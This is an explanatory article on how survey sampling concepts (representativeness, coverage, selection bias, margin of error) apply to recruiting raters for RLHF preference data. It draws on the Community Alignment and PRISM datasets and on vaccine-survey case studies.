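# Survey sampling methods for collecting human preference data

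## How human preferences are collected and used to train AI

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about which of several AI outputs is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to train and compare models. A rater is a person who makes these judgments, and a preference comparison is a single judgment by one rater that one answer is better than another. Pollsters and official statisticians use survey sampling methods to choose respondents and weight their answers so that a few thousand people can represent a whole country. Developers have rarely applied these methods to raters, most of whom come from convenience samples, meaning whoever was easiest to recruit.

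The main training procedure that uses preference comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers as the raters would. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers also train on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct, so human preferences mostly govern style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Language models also supply some of the preference judgments. Lambert notes that these synthetic comparisons perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that the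 leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### From a prompt to a score

A comparison begins with a prompt, the text that a user types. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), an introduction for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's feedback on many language models. One participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, and the training record contains the prompt, both answers and that choice.

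The preferred answer in this example was also correct, but Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Interfaces differ in how precisely annotators can rate their preferences. A common format is a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. The researchers still reduced each rating to a binary choice before training the reward model, so slight and strong preferences were recorded in the same way.

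To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% probability if the gap is 1 and 88% if the gap is 2. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

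The reward model itself is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. During training it scores both answers in each record, and an optimizer adjusts it to minimize the average, across all records, of

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. The language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

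Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Because of the penalty, the answer's reward equals a constant times the logarithm of this ratio, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore use the scaled logarithm in the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward model's scores.

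The formula does not identify the rater. Liu and colleagues note that the standard model in effect applies a single preference mechanism to everybody, and that ignoring differences between raters can bias the scores. If 70% of raters always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85 in A's favour, the same as if every rater picked A seven times in ten. If the proportions in the rater pool were reversed, the gap would favour B, and training would push the language model towards B. The loss is also averaged over records regardless of who produced them, so a rater who contributes 500 comparisons has ten times the weight of one who contributes 50.

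### Labelling as a kind of survey

Preference comparisons are a form of labelling, the machine-learning term for any task in which people attach judgments to data. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that labelling looks much like a web survey on screen, since a person reads a question and picks from a set of answers. They argue that AI researchers could learn from survey methodology, the study of how to collect data from people, because surveys and labelling both need answers that capture each person's actual judgment and respondents who represent the relevant population.

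A survey estimates a figure for a population, such as the share of US adults without health insurance, whereas labelling trains a model to predict labels for cases that nobody has labelled. Eckman and colleagues therefore argue that the labels on any single item need not mirror public opinion, so long as the dataset as a whole represents the population's views. Survey respondents answer many different questions and stop when the questions run out, while raters make a long series of similar judgments and often decide when to stop. Because one rater can make many judgments, a file of 10,000 comparisons may hold the opinions of 10,000 people or of 40.

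Surveys and labelling also locate the truth in different places. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express this in the notation of measurement error. When a survey asks how many hours of television someone watched last week, the true value belongs to that respondent, and the answer is the true value plus some error. Machine learning has traditionally attached the true value to the item: a photograph contains a bicycle or it does not, whoever is looking. For tasks where people can reasonably disagree, Chew and colleagues write rater $i$'s true judgment of item $j$ as

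$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared view of the item and $\delta_{ij}$ is the rater's own stable departure from it. If $\delta_{ij}$ is close to zero for everybody, any careful rater will do and sampling hardly matters. The larger these departures are, the more the result depends on who takes part. Eckman and colleagues suspect that opinion-based labels, including those for RLHF, depend on the characteristics of the rater more than factual labels do.

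### Random error, bias and the margin of error

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of US adults would prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one. US adults are the target population, the group the data should represent. The developer draws people from a list or other source, called the sampling frame, which may miss part of the target population. The people the developer picks are the sample, and those who agree to take part are the respondents. The share of respondents who prefer the cautious answer is the estimate.

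Even a flawless procedure gives a slightly different estimate each time, because chance decides who enters the sample. This is random error. For a simple random sample, in which everyone in the frame has the same chance of selection, the standard error measures its typical size:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the true share and $n$ is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and an even split of opinion, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. Pollsters multiply it by 1.96 to get a margin of error of about 3 points. About 95 in 100 such samples would give an estimate within that margin of $p$.

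The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size $n$, so halving the margin takes four times as many people. Doubling a sample of 1,000 reduces it by about one percentage point, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). Subgroups have wider margins. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents are Hispanic, the margin for that group is 6.9 points.

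Bias is error that persists in one direction however often one repeats the survey. In Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, part of a textbook on social research, Matthew Salganik defines it as the difference between the true value and the average of many repeated estimates. Bias and random error combine as follows:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + SE^2$$

If the raters a developer can recruit favour the cautious answer by 6 points more than the public does, the typical total error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 6.2 points with 1,000 raters and 6.0 with 100,000.

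The best-known case is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election, which Salganik recounts in the "Representation" section of *Bit by Bit*. The magazine mailed ballots to 10 million people, mostly from telephone directories and car registration records, and received 2.4 million back. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 0.06 points, but the magazine predicted that Alf Landon would win, and Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. People with telephones and cars were wealthier than other voters and more inclined to support Landon, and Landon's supporters were more likely to return the ballot.

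AAPOR restricts the margin of error to probability samples, in which every participant had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Even for these samples, the margin covers only sampling error. *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy, 2024) cites an analysis of more than 30,000 polls from 45 countries that found errors considerably larger than sampling variation would produce. A post on a statistics blog, *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), summarizes a study by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, which found that total error in US election polls from 1998 to 2014 was about twice what the reported margins implied. That ratio is specific to those polls, and it can be much higher for a very large volunteer sample. Pollsters can measure the excess error by comparing their polls with election results, but AI developers have no equivalent count of the share of people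 who prefer one chatbot answer to another.

### Who answers and how they answer

Survey researchers also sort errors by source. Errors of representation concern who answers, and errors of measurement concern how they answer. Sampling methods affect representation, the main subject of what follows. *TED-On* (2019), a paper on data from online platforms, lists the components of representation error that Robert Groves and colleagues set out in a standard textbook. Coverage error arises when the frame does not match the target population, and sampling error when the sample differs from the frame. Error also arises when people in the sample do not take part, and when researchers make adjustments afterwards to correct the sample's balance.

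Measurement error would remain even if the whole target population took part. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Those who answered the two questions on separate screens flagged more tweets than those who saw both on one screen. In another study, raters were less likely to flag a tweet the later it appeared in the sequence. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly treats preference comparisons as survey measurements that reflect the interface as well as the person's preferences.

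Some responses may reflect no preference at all. Survey researchers call these non-attitudes, and the evidence for them goes back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF has the same problem, and a related one in that raters interpret the same term differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will pass a consistency test because each sticks to one interpretation. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters in an analysis of human feedback, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

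Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should establish whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They accept that a choice between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably captures a real preference, but they are concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden judgments. In practice, measurement is hard to separate from representation, because removing inconsistent raters changes who is left in the sample. If inconsistency is more common in some groups than in others, removing these raters will also shift whose preferences the data contain.

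## What a representative sample of raters would represent

The usual standard for deciding which raters to recruit or remove is that the mix should be "representative", but the word has no agreed definition. In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected examples of its use from scientific and non-scientific writing and called for more specific terms. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six meanings from the early papers in the series. Some writers use the word as praise without evidence, and others use it as a stand-in for a sampling method they describe later. The other four meanings are claims about the sample: that nothing steered selection towards particular people, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that its members are typical cases, or that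 it covers the population's variety.

Machine learning researchers still use "representative" as praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the documentation of a 2021 dataset of questions about time. Its creators called the dataset representative of all such information because they had sampled it from large Wikipedia passages.

### Matching, random selection and coverage

A sample matches its target population on a trait if each group makes up the same share of both. It can match on one trait but not another, as *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out, and no sample can match on everything. Five age groups, two genders, five ethnic groups, four levels of education and four regions make 800 combinations, so 1,000 raters would average just over one person per combination.

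*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the hope that a sample can match a population on every trait to Anders Kiær, a Norwegian statistician of the 1890s, who compared a sample to a small barrel with the same mix of contents as a large one. The paper contrasts this hope with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress of the whole world but cannot decide whether one delegate stands for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards. In practice, researchers have to choose which traits a sample should match.

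Matching on the chosen traits removes only part of the error. Let $W_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $w_g$ its share of the sample. Let $p_g$ be the proportion of the whole group that prefers a cautious answer, and $q_g$ the proportion among those members who take part. Then

$$\text{error} = \sum_g (w_g - W_g)\,p_g + \sum_g w_g\,(q_g - p_g)$$

Matching makes the first sum zero. If participants in every group favour caution by 6 points more than their group as a whole, the second sum is 6 points, and a perfectly matched sample still overstates support for caution by that amount.

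Random selection deals with the second sum because, on average, the people it picks do not differ from the rest of their group, even on traits that nobody measured. This holds only if the people selected take part. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman used this property to define a representative *method* rather than a representative sample. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) explains that Neyman's method must let the researcher attach a margin of error to every sample it could produce, and that these margins must hold as often as stated, whatever the population is like. Chasalow and Levy note that a sample with the wrong proportions can still come from a representative method in this sense. The researchers only need to know each person's inclusion probability to correct for it.

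Zhao prefers to judge the sample itself, and calls it representative if it is balanced on all relevant features, however the researchers drew it. One reason is that social scientists rarely achieve true random selection, so requiring it would give them no way to compare imperfect samples. Rater pools have the same problem. But it is hard to know which features are relevant. Zhao describes national mental health surveys in the United States and Germany that adjusted their samples for different lists of traits, with little explanation, and an Australian one that made no such adjustment.

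Coverage requires some minimum number of people from every group that matters. Random selection doesn't guarantee this: a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. Chasalow and Levy point out that some machine learning researchers use "representative" for datasets with equal numbers from each group. Such a dataset doesn't match the population when the groups differ in size. Suppose that group A is 90% of the population and 40% of its members prefer the cautious answer, while group B is the other 10% and 80% of its members prefer it. Support for the cautious answer would be 44% in a matched sample and 60% in a sample with equal numbers from each group. The equal sample gives a better measurement of group B, but the developer has to reweight it before reporting a figure for the whole population.

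### Representing people politically

People who hear that raters are representative may also assume that the raters speak for the public. Chasalow and Levy draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who treated resemblance as one of several ways a person can stand for others, along with expertise, authorization and accountability.

Their main example is American crop reporting. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in each town to choose a man of good judgement to report on local crops, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. The reporters were useful because they knew more than their neighbours. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department began asking farmers only about their own farms, so it mattered whether those farms resembled the rest. Probability sampling eventually solved that problem but also ended the department's long relationships with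 its volunteers.

Raters in a matched sample are in a similar position to the farmers who came after the volunteers. They resemble other people, but nobody authorized them to act for anyone, and they do not control what the developer does with their answers. Chasalow and Levy warn that calling a process representative can give it legitimacy it hasn't earned.

### Choosing the target population

All of these definitions assume a target population. Eckman and colleagues leave open whether it should be the people who regularly use a model or the people it affects. A developer could also choose the citizens of a country or everyone in the world.

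One reason to sample current users is that they read the answers and the developer can usually reach them. Their preferences are also the best guide to whether they will keep using the product. But a sample of current users leaves out people who tried the model and gave up on it, so training on users' preferences may mainly improve the model for people it already suits. The developer must also decide whether to give equal weight to each person or to each conversation. If a tenth of users have half of all conversations, they get 10% of the weight when people are weighted equally and 50% when conversations are.

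Citizens are a natural population to sample when a public agency uses the model, or when a government wants to know what the public would accept. Every adult counts equally, and researchers can check the sample against census figures. But many citizens will never use the model, and some of their answers may be non-attitudes, given without a real opinion behind them.

Models also affect people who never type a prompt, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer summarizes with a chatbot. Chasalow and Levy report two arguments for including affected people in decisions about such systems, that they have a right to a say and that they know things about the consequences that designers do not. But there is seldom a list of affected people to sample from, and people disagree about who counts as a stakeholder.

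The argument for sampling the whole world is that people in many countries use general-purpose models and are affected by them. A proportional sample of 1,000 people would include about 350 from India and China combined and about 40 from the United States. No single sampling frame covers the world's population, so in practice a developer would have to combine national samples.

The choice of population can reverse a result. Suppose a model is sold in the United States, India and Brazil, and the cautious answer is preferred by 40% of Americans, 60% of Indians and 50% of Brazilians, with users in each country having the same preferences as everyone else there. If 50% of users are American, 30% Indian and 20% Brazilian, 48% of users prefer caution. If the three countries' adults divide 20%, 70% and 10%, 55% of adults do. A single reward model for all three countries would therefore learn one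 ranking from a perfect sample of users and the opposite ranking from a perfect sample of adults. Training a separate version for each country would avoid this conflict, but it would not resolve disagreements within a country.

A medical question, such as whether to stop taking blood-pressure tablets that cause dizziness, raises different problems. Whether stopping is dangerous is a factual question, so the developer needs raters with medical knowledge, chosen for their expertise as the early crop reporters were. Patients can reasonably differ over how bluntly the answer should state the risk. The most relevant raters for that judgment are people who take such tablets, including those who have never used a chatbot, and they would be a minority in a general sample of citizens. A worldwide sample would also mix people who can see a doctor tomorrow with people who live a day's journey from one,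 and the best advice for them may differ. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a similar proposal, in which each healthcare provider would compare algorithms on a test set from its own population.

A developer whose model handles both kinds of request therefore needs more than one target population and has to say which one each set of comparisons is meant to represent.

### Prompts and answers are samples too

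Every preference comparison also includes one of the many prompts people might write and a few of the many answers a model might give. In a statement such as "60% of people prefer the cautious answer", the 60% is an average over prompts and candidate answers as well as people.

If $n$ randomly chosen raters all judge the same $m$ randomly chosen prompts, the standard error of the average is roughly

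$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{m}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ measures how much raters differ from one another and $\sigma_p$ how much prompts do. (The formula omits a smaller term for reactions specific to one rater and one prompt.) Suppose both are 20 percentage points. With 3,000 raters and 60 prompts, the raters contribute 0.4 points to the standard error and the prompts 2.6. Recruiting another 3,000 raters would make almost no difference. If the researchers pick the prompts by hand, the formula doesn't apply to them at all, and the results may not carry over to other prompts.

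Candidate answers can cause a more basic failure. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is $r = \alpha q + \beta v$, where $q$ is how well written it is and $v$ is how religious it is. The gap that enters the Bradley–Terry formula is then

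$$r_A - r_B = \alpha(q_A - q_B) + \beta(v_A - v_B)$$

If both candidate answers are secular, $v_A = v_B$ and $\beta$ drops out, so the data can't distinguish a devout rater from an atheist. Even a perfect sample of raters can't show a preference for something that none of the candidate answers contains.

### The Community Alignment survey

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested whether this happens with ordinary prompts. They used two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, these scales separated people's preferences particularly well.

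For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers selected 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. Each participant saw a random 20 of these, with four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model. The researchers picked the other three by hand, two from opposite ends of a value scale and one from the middle. Seventy per cent of the sets of answers used the two Inglehart–Welzel scales, and the rest varied in individualism or views on gender roles.

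A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a middle answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0, and each participant's position on a scale was their average score. In all five countries, most people were near the middle of both scales, with substantial numbers towards each combination of extremes. The scales did not explain differences between countries on these everyday prompts, so a separate model for each country would leave most of the disagreement on these values in place.

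The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the middle one. GPT-4o judged 80–91% of the hand-labelled answers correctly. In English, almost every model scored on the secular-rational side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

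Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is the share of people whose values lie within or beyond the region the models occupy, not the share of answers that people liked. One low-scoring model is enough to enlarge that region, so the measure favors the models.

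The main analysis excludes every case in which a participant chose the default answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these cases because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so that side often had two of the four answers. When they included the defaults, scores shifted towards self-expression, although a significant share of people in each country still leaned towards survival values. The survey is good evidence that models' answers cover a narrow range of values, but much weaker evidence that most people dislike those answers, since Americans chose the default more often than the other three answers combined.

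### Deliberately varied candidates

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, by running a model several times with some randomness. When Zhang and colleagues did this for their 60 prompts, a set of four answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. If every prompt had the same chance of producing a traditional answer, that chance would be about 4% per answer, because $1-(1-0.04)^4 \approx 0.15$. A set would then need about 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

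The researchers reached 60% with four answers by asking one model to write them together and "represent diverse values", without naming the values. Coverage of survival values rose to 53%. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of answer makes another of the same type less likely.

They next tested whether the extra variety helps training, using prompts from PRISM. A GPT-4o judge took the place of human raters and always chose the answer closest to a given value. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's, where 50% means no change. The results for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, with DPO were:

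| Value the judge favoured | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Collecting answers from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers. This advantage held for most of the other training methods. One exception came when the researchers put examples of survival-oriented choices in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it. The smaller model then won 42.8% of comparisons using varied answers and 49.4% using answers from 21 models. Because the same judge made every choice, the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers. But it covers only two value scales, and Zhang and colleagues describe the evidence for their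 method as weaker than the evidence against independent sampling.

Varied candidates cover a wider range of answers but match the model's normal output less closely. Raters see answers that the model would rarely give by itself, so the share of raters who choose each type of answer does not estimate how satisfied they would be with the model in normal use. Including the model's default answer among the varied ones helps, and the researchers did this for the first turn of each conversation in their own dataset.

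### "Balanced" and "nationally representative"

That dataset, Community Alignment, is separate from the YouGov survey. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. A labelling company recruited the raters in 2025 and paid them by the hour. They judged answers to prepared prompts and to prompts of their own. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement over the same answers. A Llama model wrote the prepared prompts and was instructed to avoid several subjects, including politics and physical health, so judgments on those prompts are little help with the blood-pressure question, however well chosen the raters are.

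The survey's target population was each country's adults, whereas the dataset aimed to match each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, education and ethnicity. Where there was no data on users' ethnicity, it used national figures. Recruitment fell well short of these targets. In India 69% of the raters were men. Many people over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. Raters also had to know some English to follow the instructions, which probably made it harder to recruit people with less education outside the United States.

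Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave of recruitment aimed at under-represented groups. They then used an algorithm designed for selecting citizens' assemblies to choose subsets of raters, totalling 2,215 of the 3,603, that came close to the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. Every group in these subsets is within 5 percentage points of its target, except people aged 55 and over in France and Italy, who are within 10.

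PRISM called samples matched on the same three traits "representative". Zhang and colleagues call theirs "balanced" and reserve "nationally representative" for the YouGov survey, which also matched education and region but matched ethnicity only in the United States. The two samples differ greatly in education. In the balanced US subset, 41% of raters have at least some graduate education, almost the same share as before balancing.

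YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers, so "nationally representative" here refers to matching, not random selection. Participants in India saw the survey in Hindi or English, which excludes anyone who reads neither. The pooled sample of 15,000 includes 3,000 people from each country, giving Italy as much weight as India, so it represents the five national populations separately, not their combined population.

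## Selection bias in rater pools

Selection bias arises only when whatever makes people join a rater pool also shapes what they prefer. A pool can therefore differ from its target population without giving wrong results. For example, having too many left-handed raters does no harm if left-handed and right-handed people prefer the same answers.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether US adults prefer answer A or answer B to some prompt, and recruits raters from a crowdwork platform, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The platform's raters are much younger than the population, and younger people like answer A more. (The figures are invented.)

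| Age group | Share of pool | Share of population | Prefer answer A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18–34 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| 35–54 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 55 and over | 5% | 37% | 35% |

Multiplying each group's preference by its share gives 56% support for A in the rater pool and 47% in the adult population. If every rater contributed one comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap would be 0.25 in A's favour, whereas comparisons from the whole population would give a gap of 0.10 in B's favour.

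A general formula gives the size of the error. Let $\pi_i$ be person $i$'s participation propensity, the probability that this person ends up among the raters, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise. Then, to a close approximation,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi, y)}{\bar{\pi}}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average propensity. The covariance is the average of $\pi_i y_i$ minus the product of the two separate averages. It is positive if people who prefer A are more likely to take part.

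If one adult in 1,000 joins the pool, the age mix in the table implies propensities of 2.33 per 1,000 for the youngest group, 0.76 for the middle group and 0.14 for the oldest. A young adult is 17 times as likely to take part as someone aged 55 or over. Dividing the covariance of 0.000088 by the average propensity of 0.001 gives 0.088, or 8.8 percentage points, which is the gap between the unrounded figures for the pool (56.25%) and the population (47.45%).

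If all three age groups liked A equally, the covariance would be zero however young the pool was. The same raters could therefore give a good estimate of which of two summaries the public finds easier to read, but a poor estimate of how bluntly the public thinks a chatbot should give bad news. The bias also depends only on relative propensities, so doubling everyone's chance of taking part, for example by advertising twice as much in the same places, doubles the number of raters without changing the bias.

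Matching the age mix would remove all of this error only if participants and non-participants of the same age have the same preferences. If 50% of the older people on the platform preferred A, compared with 35% of older people generally, the estimated support for A would still be 53% in a pool with the right age mix.

### Why a larger pool doesn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, made this formula exact by replacing each person's propensity with what actually happened. Let $R_i$ be 1 if person $i$ took part and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ people out of a population of $N$ take part. The error is then the covariance of $R$ and $y$, divided by $n/N$. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ depends only on $n/N$. Substituting these gives

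$$\text{estimate} - \text{truth} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much people's preferences differ. On a yes-or-no question, it is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split and 0 when everyone agrees. The square root shrinks as the sample covers more of the population. $\rho$ is the correlation between taking part and holding the preference, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any dataset, however people came to be in it, as long as the recorded answers are accurate.

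Random sampling keeps $\rho$ tiny, at a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For 250 million adults that is 0.00006. Nothing keeps it that small when people select themselves. Suppose a million of those adults volunteer their views on an evenly split question, and $\rho$ is 0.005. The error is $0.005 \times \sqrt{249} \times 0.5$, or 3.9 percentage points, while the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.1 points. Meng measures the loss by asking how large a simple random sample would have the same typical error:

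$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{N-n} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = 0.004016 \times 40{,}000 \approx 160$$

The million volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 160 randomly chosen people. Even a correlation as small as 0.005 means, in this case, that about 43 in every 10,000 people on one side of the question volunteered, compared with 37 in every 10,000 on the other.

Meng found a correlation of about that size in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400.

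In the age example, a pool of 10,000 raters is about as accurate as a random sample of 32 adults, and expanding it to 100,000 with the same mix does not improve its accuracy. Reducing the correlation is more effective than adding raters. Since $n_{\text{eff}}$ is inversely proportional to $\rho^2$, halving the correlation quadruples the effective sample size.

A developer can't calculate $\rho$ from the pool alone, because everyone in the pool took part. Meng could calculate it because election results provided the true figure. Developers have no such benchmark, so the best evidence of how far selection can distort a large dataset comes from other fields.

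### Large surveys of vaccine uptake

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys' 2021 estimates of how many US adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with the health authorities' official count. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran one of the surveys through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 per round, and the survey by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos had about 1,000.

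By mid-May the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points, the Census Bureau's survey by 14 and the Axios–Ipsos poll by 4.2. The Axios–Ipsos poll was the smallest of the three, yet its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and had essentially no chance of containing the official figure. In April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

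Education explains part of the error, as age does in the invented example. People with no education beyond high school made up 39% of US adults but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after the survey's adjustments, which did not include education. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. In the Census Bureau's data, 39% of them had received a dose by late March, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees.

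Education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship and living in a rural area also affected both whether people got vaccinated and whether they took part. Neither large survey recorded partisanship. This is more worrying for a developer with a rater pool, because the Census Bureau had an excellent address list and far more experience than any AI company, and it still missed some trait that mattered.

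The Axios–Ipsos poll did well because Ipsos recruited its respondents by post from a list of addresses, not because the poll was small. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, an international version of the Facebook survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 points on average, while a survey with about 2,700 overestimated it by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points, usually an overestimate.

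### Can a biased pool still rank things correctly?

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the paper by Bradley and colleagues. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but objected that they had designed it mainly to detect changes over time and differences between places. If every state's figure is 15 points too high, the order of the states is still correct.

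They tested this by asking how large a random sample would have to be to rank the 50 states by vaccination rate as accurately as the Facebook survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March, when the survey was close to its worst performance, and between 15,000 and 20,000 in the summer. For estimating a national percentage, the same responses were less accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

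Bradley and colleagues' figures partly support this. The rank correlation between the Facebook survey's state estimates and the official ones (where 1 means identical order) was 0.31 in March, when states had similar rates, and 0.78 in May. They also found that both large surveys overestimated how quickly vaccination was rising, so the bias changed over time.

Developers often need only a ranking of answers or models, but a biased pool can still produce the wrong one. Bias that affects every candidate equally, such as raters scoring all models 5 points too high on a 100-point scale, leaves the order unchanged. Preference comparisons already remove this kind of bias, because a rater who is generous to both answers must still choose between them. They don't remove the pool's tendency to favour one answer over another, which changes rankings directly. In the age example, young people prefer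 A to B, so the pool puts the two answers in the wrong order. A developer therefore needs to know whether different groups of people favour different models.

### How PRISM's rankings changed with the sample

PRISM, the source of the earlier example about the South African president, is one of the few datasets that can test this, because it links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, they wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The researchers asked them to talk about their values or controversial subjects in some conversations and let them choose any topic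 in others.

To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into pairwise wins and losses. They then imagined a walker moving at random between models, more often towards a model that beats the current one, and scored each model by the share of time the walker spends there. They also recalculated the ranking for different groups of participants. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa.

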